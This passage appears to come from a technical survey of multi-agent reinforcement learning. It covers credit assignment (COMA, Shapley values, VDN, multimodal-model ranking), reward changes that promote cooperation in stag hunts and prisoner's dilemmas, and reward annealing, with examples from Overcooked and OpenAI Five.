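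Suppose one rover is already at the site that needs two rovers, and a second rover goes there 30% of the time. Going is worth 10 and staying away is worth 0, so the baseline is 0.3 × 10 = 3. The advantage is 7 for going and −3 for staying away, whereas the difference reward would be 10 and 0.

The baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the average stays the same for any baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. Suppose the second rover's policy has one parameter, the logarithm of its odds of going. Without a baseline, the update to this parameter is proportional to 7 when the rover goes and 0 when it stays away. With the baseline, these values are 4.9 and 0.9. Both pairs average 2.1 when the rover goes 30% of the time, but the second pair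 varies less.

COMA therefore doesn't solve the lone-rover problem. If no partner is at the site, going there and staying away are both worth 0, so the advantage of either action is 0.

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) is practical because it needs neither a resettable simulator nor a default action. Its critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs a value for each of agent i's actions. With five agents and ten actions each, the critic needs 10 outputs instead of one for each of the 100,000 joint actions.

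Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in four StarCraft battles, with 35 training runs for each method. The agents received a team reward for damage at every step, so rewards weren't sparse. The table shows the percentage of battles won. The first row gives the better of two methods with independent critics, and the second gives a method with a central critic that uses the ordinary value of the state as its baseline instead of COMA's.

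| | 3 marines | 5 marines | 5 wraiths | 2 dragoons, 3 zealots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent critics | 56 | 63 | 57 | 27 |
| Central critic, ordinary baseline | 83 | 71 | 76 | 39 |
| COMA | 87 | 81 | 82 | 47 |

COMA's baseline added 4 to 10 percentage points in each of the four battles, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all except the wraith battle. Switching to a central critic made a bigger difference than the baseline in three of the four battles.

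### Dividing the team's score

Difference rewards don't add up to the team's score. At the rover site, they total 20 with two rovers and 0 with three, although the team scores 10 both times. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide the score exactly. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, in every possible order. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount that the score rises when it joins:

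Sh_i = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)], summed over every group C of agent i's teammates

Here n is the number of agents, |C| is the size of group C, which may be empty, and v(C) is the score the group would earn by itself. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which the members of C, and no other agents, join before agent i.

With three rovers at the site, the second to join always adds 10 and the others add nothing. Each rover is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets its average contribution of 10/3, or about 3.33. With two rovers, each gets 5.

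Dividing the reward by Shapley value can reward an agent for doing something that doesn't help the team. Suppose a second site is worth 3 points and needs only one rover. If the third rover goes there, the team scores 13 and that rover gets 3. If it joins the other two instead, the team scores only 10, but the rover gets 3.33. A difference reward would give it 3 for going to the second site and 0 for joining the others.

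Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Shapley Q-value* that Shapley values guarantee the best team result in convex games. By the standard definition, a game is convex if an agent always adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one within it. The three-rover site doesn't meet this condition, because a rover adds 10 points when it joins one other rover but nothing when it joins two. Wang and colleagues state a weaker condition, that separate groups never lose by merging. The site meets this one, but the 10 points still can't be divided so that every pair of rovers gets the 10 it could earn by itself. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover teams with this kind of redundancy.

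Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because they account for every group of teammates an agent could join. With 20 agents, each agent has 524,288 possible groups. Wang and colleagues' algorithm, SQDDPG, trains a network to estimate directly how much an agent adds to a group. In tests on navigation, hunting prey and crossing a traffic junction, SQDDPG learned faster than MADDPG, COMA and two kinds of independent learner. *SHAQ* (2021) applies the same idea to Q-learning.

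Sunehag and colleagues assume that the team's value is the sum of one value per agent, each based on that agent's own observations. Their value-decomposition network (VDN) learns these values from the team reward, without using counterfactuals. In two-player maze tasks, it did much better than either independent learners or a single learner that controlled both agents.

Summing the agents' individual values works poorly when agents are redundant. Suppose one rover is enough to earn 10 points, but the team loses 1 point for each rover that goes. The team scores 0 if neither goes, 9 if one goes and 8 if both go. If all four combinations are equally common in training, the best-fitting sum adds 4 points for each rover that goes, so both go and the team scores 8 instead of 9. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) analyses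 the limits of VDN and QMIX in a similar game, where two agents each choose whether to repair a component.

### Contributions ranked by a multimodal model

Robots with cameras and a reward only at the end of the task give these methods little to work with. The designer has no formula for what each robot added, and a critic rarely gets a reward from which to learn. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MARS-RA*, instead get their estimates from a large multimodal model, which can process both images and text:

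1. Give the model a description of the task and the camera images of two robots, and ask which robot is contributing more. Repeat this for every pair, in both orders, because the order of the images can bias the answer.
2. Fit a score to each robot so that the scores predict how often the model prefers one robot to another. The formula is the one that ARMS uses to compare segments of behaviour, known as the Bradley–Terry model.
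3. Convert the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and use each robot's number as its potential. Set the potential to zero at the end of the episode.
4. Train the robots with MAPPO on the task reward plus the weighted, discounted change in potential.

With two robots, each robot's potential is the share of comparisons it wins. A robot whose share rises from 0.25 to 0.75 earns 0.99 × 0.75 − 0.25, or about 0.49, before weighting, and its partner loses about 0.50. By comparison, finishing the task earns 1. The potential measures a robot's standing relative to its teammates, so two idle robots have the same potentials as two that work equally hard.

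Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested this in simulation on three tasks. Robots could run out of battery and drop out for a while. The table shows the final success rates.

| | MAPPO | MARS-RA |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots pass through a gate | 2% | 52% |
| Three robots herd sheep | 6% | 68% |
| Four robots collect balls | 3% | 46% |

QMIX and COMA learned no meaningful cooperation. SQDDPG did better with two robots than with larger teams, perhaps because its estimates get worse as the number of possible groups grows. Success rates were lower and less stable when the multimodal model scored each robot directly instead of comparing pairs. But in Overcooked, direct scores worked about as well as comparisons, so the ranking step seems to matter less when the task has clear objectives.

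The comparisons were often wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues checked them against a detailed reward that the simulator can calculate for each robot. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used in the main tests, was right 70% of the time and GPT-5.1 72%, while three small Qwen models scored between 43% and 52%. Most errors happened when the robots faced a wall and the images contained nothing useful. Querying a model more often averages out random errors, which helped the weaker models most, but it can't correct errors that the model makes consistently. The researchers used the detailed reward only as a check, so the results don't show how much better the robots would learn from accurate credit.

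The potential-based guarantee is also less certain to hold here than in a fixed team. The potential changes during training, which doesn't break the guarantee if the terms still cancel. But the published formula sets the potential to zero only at the end of an episode, so a robot that drops out earlier with a potential of 0.75 keeps that extra reward unless the program subtracts it.

For a test on real hardware, Wang, Zhao and colleagues scanned a room, trained two robots in a simulated copy of it and then had them pass through the actual doorway. The multimodal model is used only in training, so the robots ran without it. They succeeded in 16 of 25 attempts (64%), close to the 67% they reached in simulation. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

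## Can self-interested agents be made cooperative by changing their rewards?

The methods described so far mostly assume a team that shares one reward. Agents with different owners or different jobs may each have their own reward, and cooperation can then fail even if each agent's contribution is known exactly. In some games, cooperation is risky because an agent benefits from it only if its partner cooperates too. In others, an agent gets more reward by not cooperating, whatever its partner does. Changing the rewards can help in both cases, but in the second it has to change the game's equilibria.

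### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Each cell of the table gives agent 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2 hunts stag | Agent 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both agents to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. If an agent expects its partner to hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p on average and hunting hare earns 3. A selfish agent should therefore hunt stag only if p is above 3/4. An untrained partner picks stag about half the time, so selfish agents tend to settle on hare, which is another case of relative overgeneralisation.

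A prosocial reward gives an agent some weight on what its partner receives:

U = (1 − α) · own reward + α · partner's reward

When the weight α on the other agent's payoff is 0, the agent is selfish, and when α is 1/2, both payoffs count equally. OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2, used a similar weight called team spirit.

At α = 1/2, the reward for hunting stag alone rises from 0 to 1.5, because the partner's hare now counts. The reward for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag drops from 3 to 1.5. Stag is then worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p) on average and hare 1.5p + 3(1 − p), so the threshold above which an agent prefers stag falls to p = 3/8. With an untrained partner (p = 1/2), an agent now prefers stag, by 2.75 to 2.25. Both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, since an agent that switched to stag alone would lower its prosocial reward from 3 to 1.5, but learning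 is less likely to end there.

### Making one agent prosocial

A designer may control only one of the agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) analysed this case in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, using a simple model of learning. Each agent has a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt stag, picks the best action given that belief, and updates the belief after seeing the partner's action. Both agents hunt stag from then on if both beliefs start above the agents' thresholds, and settle on hare if both start below.

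Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either agent's α enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead to stag. In the game above, the threshold is 3(1 − α)/4. The prosocial agent can gain even when measured by its original reward, because it becomes more likely to get 4 instead of 3.

One prosocial agent isn't always enough for cooperation. Suppose both agents start with a belief of 1/2 and adjust it at the same speed, but only the first is prosocial, with α = 1/2. The first agent hunts stag and its selfish partner hunts hare, so the first agent's belief falls towards its threshold of 3/8 while the partner's rises towards 3/4. The first agent's belief is closer to its threshold, so it switches to hare before its partner switches to stag. It would need an α above 2/3 to keep hunting stag until its partner switched. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly avoid values above 1/2, because an agent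 that weights its partner's reward above its own may learn behaviour that lowers their combined reward.

In experiments on a two-player matrix game, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed success. With five players, making one agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted stag if the other four played only with that agent. It had little effect if everyone played with everyone.

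Prosocial rewards also failed in the weak-link game, where players coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial. In this game, each player chooses an effort level and receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus a penalty for its own effort. High effort is wasted if any other player slacks, and if each of the other four independently makes full effort 90% of the time, all four do so only 66% of the time.

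Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained pairs of neural-network agents in longer games, three of them on a 5 × 5 grid:

- **Markov Stag Hunt.** Plants give 1 point to the agent that picks them. A stag gives both agents 5 points if they step on it together, but an agent that does so alone loses points. The stag follows whichever agent is nearest.
- **Harvest.** A young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, and a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents, whoever picks it.
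- **Escalation.** The agents earn 1 point each for every marked square they step on together. If one breaks the streak, the other pays a penalty that grows with the streak's length.

A fourth game adapted the Escalation rules to the video game Pong. Prosocial rewards generally improved coordination. Making only one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but did little in Markov Stag Hunt. Harvest agents often pick a mature plant by accident, and if one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In Markov Stag Hunt, the agent being chased tends to step on the stag while its partner is elsewhere, so even a prosocial agent learns to stay away. When both agents are prosocial, each also has a reason to join its partner at the stag, because that spares the partner the penalty for being there alone.

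In another version, the stag ran away. Even with moderate penalties, the agents never learned to hunt it because they almost never reached it at the same time. A prosocial reward doesn't solve this sparse-reward problem, and Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that it may slow learning by adding noise when an agent has little influence on others' rewards.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in the stag hunt, so the agents only need help reaching it, but it isn't an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) use a version of the dilemma in which an agent gives its partner 3 points by cooperating and earns 1 point for itself by defecting. An agent always earns 1 point more by defecting, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though each agent would earn 3 points instead of 1 if both cooperated. Potential-based shaping can't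 help because it doesn't change the equilibria.

Willis and colleagues calculate how much reward the agents must exchange to make cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to its partner. An agent gains s by defecting and 3(1 − s) by cooperating, because cooperating raises its partner's reward by 3. Cooperation is better if s is below 3/4, so giving away slightly more than a quarter is enough. The table shows agent 1's payoff before and after both agents give away 30%.

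| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates, no transfer | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 1 defects, no transfer | 4 | 1 |
| Agent 1 cooperates, 30% transfer | 3 | 1.2 |
| Agent 1 defects, 30% transfer | 2.8 | 1 |

A 30% transfer has the same effect on the agent's own choice as a prosocial reward with α = 0.3, but it moves actual points between agents and keeps their total the same.

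Agents in larger groups may need to share much more of their reward. If each agent's cooperation gives 3 points in total, spread evenly over the others, an agent in a group of n can keep at most 3/(n + 2) of its reward. That is 60% with three agents, 25% with ten and about 3% with a hundred. But if the agents stand in a circle and each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, they can keep 75% whatever the size of the group. Each agent then gives the rest only to the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it, so every agent has enough reason to cooperate.

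Willis and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that finds the smallest sufficient reward transfers for any matrix game that meets their definition of a social dilemma. On a laptop, it took 86 seconds for 17 players, and each extra player roughly tripled the time. The scheme needs known payoffs, a currency that every agent values equally, and a binding agreement. The agents may also disagree about whether to sign, because in some games an agent that expects its partner to cooperate anyway earns more by keeping its whole reward and exploiting that partner.

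### Gifts between agents

In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) object that prosocial rewards require someone with the power to make agents care about each other. In their method, every agent stays selfish, but each action comes in two versions, with and without a gift of a fixed number of points to the other agents, so agents choose whether to give instead of relying on an agreement.

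In a single-move game, a gift lowers the giver's reward and can't affect what anyone else does. Wang and colleagues prove that agents therefore give nothing in any equilibrium where they don't randomise, and that these equilibria otherwise match those of the original game. So gifting can't solve a single-move prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, it may still affect which equilibrium the agents reach, because they try out gifts while learning.

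Wang and colleagues tested this on a stag hunt that pays 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging and a negative amount for hunting alone. The table's second column follows from these payoffs, and its last two columns give the percentage of 1,024 training runs that ended with both agents hunting. A gift was worth 10 points.

| Payoff for hunting alone | Threshold for a selfish agent | Without gifts | With gifts |
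|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3/4 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 7/8 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 11/12 | 0% | 19.0% |

Gifting helped when the risk was high and slightly hurt when it was low, perhaps because the extra actions make exploration harder. Even with gifts, about four runs in five ended in the worse equilibrium. The benefit also shrank in larger groups. With four agents at the middle risk level, gifting raised the success rate only from 5.1% to 7.4%.

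Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to gifts making hunting less risky, but that explanation is incomplete for a single-move game. An agent receives its partner's gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift doesn't change which action gives the higher reward. The gain must come from how gifts affect the agents' exploration and early updates.

### Fairness and influence

Other methods add a reward that depends on how an agent compares with the rest of the group. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapt a model of fairness from economics, in which agent i's reward is

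Uᵢ = rᵢ − a · (average amount by which others are ahead of i) − b · (average amount by which i is ahead of others)

Agents that are not ahead of i count as 0 in the first average, and agents that are not behind i count as 0 in the second. Hughes and colleagues describe the term with weight a as a simple model of envy and the term with weight b as a model of guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that defects against a cooperator finishes 4 points ahead, so guilt reduces its reward from 4 to 4 − 4b. If b is more than 1/4, this is less than the 3 points it would get by cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, because a lone cooperator still earns 0 or less. The game is now a stag hunt, and the agents still have to find the better equilibrium. Envy alone makes cooperating less attractive here, because it lowers the lone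 cooperator's payoff to −4a. It can help only if agents can punish those who get ahead.

In longer games, agents earn rewards at different times, so comparing them at a single step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues compare running totals instead. At each step, the program multiplies an agent's total by a number below 1 and adds the new reward. The penalty applies at every step, so even a small weight can matter. With a multiplier of 0.95 and b = 0.05, an agent that gets one point ahead of everyone loses a total of about one point to the guilt penalty before the lead fades.

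They tested the method on groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, agents earn 1 point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to remove waste from the water supply. In Harvest (not the Peysakhovich and Lerer game of the same name), apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never return to an area that agents have stripped bare. Agents in both games can fine each other. Selfish agents did not achieve good group outcomes in either game.

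Guilt worked better in Cleanup, provided that enough agents had it. It penalizes an agent while it picks apples and others clean, so the agent doesn't have to learn from the apples running out much later. Envy did not increase cooperation in Cleanup but worked much better than guilt in Harvest, even when only one of the five agents had it. Envious agents fined those who took too many apples, which immediately made overharvesting less profitable. To choose between them, a designer therefore has to know whether agents contribute too little or take too much.

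An agent can instead receive an influence reward for changing what others do. The program compares the partner's action probabilities after the agent's actual action with their average over the actions the agent might have taken. If putting an onion on the counter raises the chance that the other cook comes to fetch it from 20% to 70%, the first cook receives a reward. This can encourage signals and handovers, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation, because blocking a doorway also changes what the partner does.

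### Exploitation and who pays

Changing one agent's reward can leave it open to exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with α = 1/2 values cooperating with a defector at 2 (half of the defector's 4 points) and mutual defection at 1. It therefore keeps cooperating and earns 0 while its selfish partner earns 4. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of this risk and advise that an agent stay selfish even in a stag hunt if its partner won't adapt.

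Willis and colleagues object that reward shaping often leaves open where the added reward comes from and why a self-interested agent would accept it. The objection matters little when one designer trains every agent, because the extra reward is just a number in the training program. If the agents belong to different companies, each owner has to agree to train its agent on something other than its own profit. If agents instead transfer reward to one another, the added reward comes out of what the group earns, but someone must enforce the transfers.

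### Cooperation without changing the rewards

Selfish agents can also learn to cooperate if they meet the right mix of partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma per episode. In a repeated game, an agent can respond to its partner's earlier moves, so cooperation can be an equilibrium without any change to the rewards. Independent learners still usually end up defecting.

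In each episode, an agent played either another learning agent or a fixed opponent, with equal probability. Each fixed opponent had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learning agents used a network that remembers the whole episode, and they weren't told who they were playing. They learned to cooperate with each other under both training algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried, a standard actor-critic method and one that chooses moves by predicting how the game will continue.

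Weis and colleagues traced the result to three steps:

1. Against varied fixed opponents, an agent learns to work out how its partner plays and adapt within the episode. Its network weights stay the same while it does this.
2. This makes it exploitable. A new agent trained against a frozen copy learned extortion, which means cooperating just enough to keep the partner cooperating while earning more than the partner does.
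3. When two extorting agents play each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more. Further training strengthens this until both mostly cooperate.

Without the fixed opponents, the agents ended up defecting. They also defected when Weis and colleagues told them at the start who their opponent was, so that they did not need to infer it. The second ablation is easier to interpret, because removing the fixed opponents also changed the data used to pretrain the predicting agents.

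The approach requires repeated play and a suitable training pool, but no payments or agreement. It was also less reliable with the actor-critic method. When Weis and colleagues ran only the third step, the actor-critic agents moved towards cooperation but sometimes returned to defection, depending on the random seed. The experiments covered only the repeated prisoner's dilemma with small networks, so it is unclear whether varied partners are enough in games like Cleanup, where cooperation takes a long series of actions.

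### Steering another agent's learning

Extortion is one form of opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its actions for their effect on what another agent learns. Unlike reward shaping, opponent shaping doesn't require any change to the rewards. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested it on language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They fine-tuned two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, to play repeated matrix games by outputting one token per move.

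In the ShapeLLM method, one copy is the shaper and the other is an ordinary learner. They play five episodes of 20 rounds in a row. The learner updates its weights after each episode to increase its reward per episode. The shaper updates only after all five, to increase its total reward over the series, so it can learn to give up reward early on if that changes how its partner plays later. The shaper's prompt contains the latest moves and a count of each outcome so far.

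In the repeated stag hunt, two ordinary learners earned an average of 1.30 points per round, and 90% of runs ended with both hunting hare. With a shaper, every run ended with both agents hunting stag, and each earned about 3.96 points per round. The shaper received no prosocial reward, but leading its partner to the stag equilibrium was in its own interest because that equilibrium was best for both.

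The same method produced exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma. Two ordinary learners each earned 1 point per round, whereas the shaper earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10. Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed the shaper's reward function so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward, and all runs ended in cooperation. The partner, whose reward function was unchanged, earned 2.86 per round. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs would not have worked, because at equilibrium the shaper would cooperate while its partner defected.

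These shapers faced partners that treated them as a fixed part of the environment. Weis and colleagues' results suggest that two agents that can shape each other may cooperate instead, but their agents were much smaller networks trained in a different way. Garcia Segura and colleagues also limited the models to a fixed set of moves, so they could not make promises or threats in words.

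## How are shaped rewards faded out, and can the reward itself be the curriculum?

Curricula and reward shaping overlap when the designer changes the reward during training. The designer can start with a large extra reward and fade it out, or start with lenient task rewards and make them stricter. Either way, the agents usually finish training on the task reward.

### Fading out the extra reward

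Annealing means changing a weight gradually during training. The shaped reward at training step t is

r = r_task + η_t · r_extra

where the weight η_t typically starts at 1 and falls to 0. Moonshot AI used annealed rewards to train its language model Kimi K2.5, and they are common in Overcooked.

Annealing protects against a mismatch between the training reward and the task reward. While η_t is above zero, a bonus that isn't potential-based can give the wrong behaviour the highest return. Once η_t reaches zero, the agents train on the task reward alone, so any Nash equilibrium they then reach is an equilibrium of the original game, whatever form the bonus took.

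With a bonus of 3 points per pickup, scaled by η, the cook who keeps picking up a dish earns 1.5η points a step. A soup that takes 40 steps earns 20 points for the delivery and 17η in bonuses, or 0.5 + 0.425η a step. Repeating the pickup therefore earns more as long as η is above about 0.47. If η falls evenly from 1 to 0 over ten million steps, making soup earns more after about 5.3 million.

By then, the cook has practised the loop for more than half of its training. It switches only if it still tries other actions often enough to discover that delivering soup gives more reward, but most algorithms explore less as training goes on. If the cook has never delivered a soup, its reward shrinks towards zero and it has no evidence that anything else would earn more.

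Annealing also changes what the critic has to predict. For a cook that makes the whole soup alone, a soup is worth 37 points when annealing starts and 20 when it ends, so the critic's estimates keep going out of date. If annealing takes ten million steps, the value drops by 1.7 points per million, which is gradual enough for the critic to adjust. Removing the bonus all at once would make every estimate for a soup wrong by 17 points.

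### Habits that outlast the bonus

A habit can also persist because the other agents have adapted to it. In the stag hunt, hunting stag gives an agent a reward of 4 if its partner does the same and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always gives 3. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 2 for hunting hare. Hare then gives 5, more than stag can give, so both agents learn to hunt hare. After the bonus fades to zero, both keep hunting hare, because an agent that switched to stag alone would get 0 instead of 3.

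The same persistence makes annealing useful when the bonus rewards cooperation. With a bonus of 2η for hunting stag, an agent prefers stag if its partner hunts stag with a probability above (3 − 2η)/4. The threshold starts at 1/4, when η is 1, so an agent whose partner chooses at random prefers stag. It rises to 1/2 when η is 0.5 and to 3/4 when the bonus is gone. Agents that hunt stag nearly every time by then will continue, but if they hunt it only 60% of the time when the designer removes the bonus, both go back to hare. The schedule should therefore depend on what the agents have learned, since a designer who fixes the number of steps in advance has to guess this.

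*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a form of opponent shaping, in which each agent's policy update includes a correction based on how its current policy will affect what the others learn. If the correction stays on, learning can settle slightly away from the original equilibrium. Learning converges to the original equilibrium if the correction fades quickly enough and the policies are already in that equilibrium's basin and stay there. The basin is the set of policies from which ordinary learning leads to the equilibrium.

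The correction fades quickly enough if the sum of α_nλ_n over all later updates is finite, where α_n is the step size of update n and λ_n is the strength of the correction. With steps of 1/n, the sum is infinite for a constant correction but finite for one that shrinks as 1/n. The proof mainly requires the correction to be bounded, so a similar argument should cover a fading bonus, although Shcherbinin and colleagues don't make that claim.

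In Shcherbinin and colleagues' stag hunt experiment, 31% of 80 runs ended in cooperation without the correction, 41% with a constant correction and 42.5% with one that faded. Fading the correction made no measurable difference compared with keeping it constant. Results were worse in Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, where they switched the correction off after 500,000 of a million steps. None of those 25 runs learned the task, compared with four of 25 runs that never had the correction. They conclude that a fixed warm-up did not reliably bring the agents into a basin from which they could recover. The theorem does not cover runs like these.

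### Sparse and dense reward in Overcooked

How much agents gain from an annealed bonus depends heavily on the kitchen. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods for training a cook to work with unfamiliar partners. Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) builds a pool of partners that behave as differently as possible. Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) gives each partner its own hidden preferences, such as a liking for fetching onions. Both methods then train a new cook with partners from the pool.

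Wang and colleagues trained each method twice, once with the usual bonuses, annealed over ten million steps, and once with only the sparse task reward. They then paired the cooks with new partners and counted only the task reward, which gives 20 points for an onion soup.

| | MEP, sparse | MEP, annealed bonus | HSP, sparse | HSP, annealed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 4.6 | 40.3 | 10.2 | 41.1 |
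| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 5.6 | 16.6 | −1.9 | 29.4 |
| Counter Circuit | 2.4 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 21.4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 133.5 | 127.4 | 130.9 | 134.0 |
| Bothway Coordination | 13.1 | 22.8 | 41.8 | 55.0 |

In Coordination Ring, where the cooks share a small circular kitchen, the bonus raised output from less than one soup per episode to about two. It made no clear difference in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has a largely self-contained workspace, so an agent early in training can make its first delivery without much help. The bonus did not help MEP in Counter Circuit, where narrow passages cause jams.

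In Bothway Coordination, both cooks can reach the onions and the pots, but only one can reach the plates and the serving station. That cook can make and deliver a soup alone, which may partly explain why HSP did fairly well there on the sparse reward. HSP averaged 41.8 with a spread of ±37, which suggests that some runs learned the task and others hardly did. With the bonus, the spread was ±3.6. The clearest effect of the bonus in that kitchen was to make training more reliable.

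This experiment has no version in which the bonus stays at full strength, so it tests the extra reward but not the annealing. The annealing schedule also lasted as long as the training, so the agents had almost no time to train on the task reward alone. MEP and HSP both supply trained partners, which makes the first delivery easier to reach than it is for two untrained agents.

Two beginners in Forced Coordination have a much harder time. Shcherbinin and colleagues report that ordinary PPO could not learn this kitchen within a million steps without shaping, but they give no data for the failed runs. They then added half of the standard shaping reward to each cook's reward and trained 25 pairs, each cook with its own policy and critic. The median final return was still zero. Only four pairs reached a return of 3 or more, and the best reached 34.5. The bonus helped a few pairs start learning,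 but a million steps, or about 2,500 episodes of 400 steps, was still too short for most of them.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, is the best-known early system that changed its reward during training. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or about 20,000 decisions per hero, so a reward only for winning would be very sparse.

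Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a hand-made reward that also covers events such as heroes dying and collecting resources. They wrote it at the start of the project from the team's knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later. They found these extra signals important for successful training and did not fade them out, but they changed how the heroes shared them during training.

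The weight that controlled the sharing is called team spirit, written τ. If ρ_i is hero i's own reward, hero i trains on

r_i = (1 − τ) · ρ_i + τ · (average reward of its team) − (average reward of the opposing team)

Suppose one hero earns 10 points, its four teammates earn nothing, and each opposing hero earns 1 point. The first hero's team then averages 2 points per hero.

| | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1 |
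|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the hero who earned 10 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Reward of each teammate | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total for the team | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Team spirit changes who gets the reward but not the total. Subtracting the opponents' average makes the two teams' rewards add up to zero, so a team gains only by doing better than its opponents. Otherwise, both teams could raise their rewards by leaving each other alone and collecting resources.

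In the main training run, τ rose from 0.3 to 1. The low starting value gives each hero a clearer signal about its own play. At τ = 0.3, a hero's reward contains 76% of what it earned and 6% of what each teammate earned. If the five heroes' rewards are independent and have equal variance, teammates account for only about 2% of the variance in that hero's reward. At τ = 1, they account for 80%. The heroes can therefore learn to fight and collect gold before they have to work out who contributed what, much as agents in CM3 first train alone.

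A low τ also makes heroes reluctant to help one another. Suppose a hero can leave a resource worth 10 points to a stronger teammate, who would get 12 from it. At τ = 0.3, the hero would lose 7.6 points of its own reward and gain 0.7 from the teammate's. At τ = 1, it would lose 2 and gain 2.4, so it leaves the resource to the teammate. As OpenAI Five improved, it began to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, but the experiment doesn't show whether team spirit was the reason.

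After the match against the champions, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final code. They raised its team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 over a day or two. They had planned to go on to 1, but stopped training when Rerun was already beating the original OpenAI Five in over 98% of games, so that level of play did not require fully shared rewards. At τ = 0.8, a hero should give up the 10-point resource only if its teammate would get more than 22.5 from it. It is unclear whether a different schedule would have done better, because the learning rate, the amount of exploration and the time over which rewards counted also changed during the run.

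Berner and colleagues introduced new parts of the game in a similar way. When they first let the agent decide when to buy a dead hero back into the game, its choices were worse than those of the fixed script that had made them before. All the heroes then adapted their strategy to games in which teammates and opponents misused the option, and the agent's overall skill dropped. So wherever possible, they first made such a change in a small share of training games and gradually raised the share to 100%. If skill fell, they went back and tried again more slowly. Each change therefore became a small curriculum, although they hadn't designed the sequence of changes as one.

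Berner and colleagues say that the shaped reward likely influenced OpenAI Five's style of play, which relied heavily on large group fights. Since the extra signals stayed in place, the agent was never trained on winning alone, which might have favoured a different style.

### Weights tuned by match results

People adjusted OpenAI Five's settings when they saw improvement stall. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019), the training process sets the reward weights itself. The task is two-against-two football with simulated physics, and a match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

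Each agent trains on a weighted sum of four terms: a reward for scoring, a penalty for conceding, a reward for moving towards the ball, and a reward for the ball moving towards the opponents' goal. Only scoring and conceding determine the result. The other two terms help agents early in training find the ball and kick it in a useful direction, but neither gives an agent a direct reason to pass.

Population-based training chooses the weights in two nested loops:

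1. Train 32 agents at once. For each match, draw four of them at random, so that every agent meets many different teammates and opponents. Each agent learns to increase its own weighted reward.
2. Rate the agents by their match results alone.
3. If an agent's expected win rate against another agent falls below 47%, it can copy that agent's network and take over settings such as reward weights.
4. Change the settings slightly at random and return to step 1.

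An agent whose reward puts too much weight on chasing the ball may collect plenty of reward, but it loses matches and is eventually replaced. The weights can therefore follow whatever schedule wins matches, so nobody has to decide in advance when to fade a bonus.

Each reward also has its own discount factor. The agent maximises the expected value of

Σ_j α_j Σ_t γ_j^t r_j(t)

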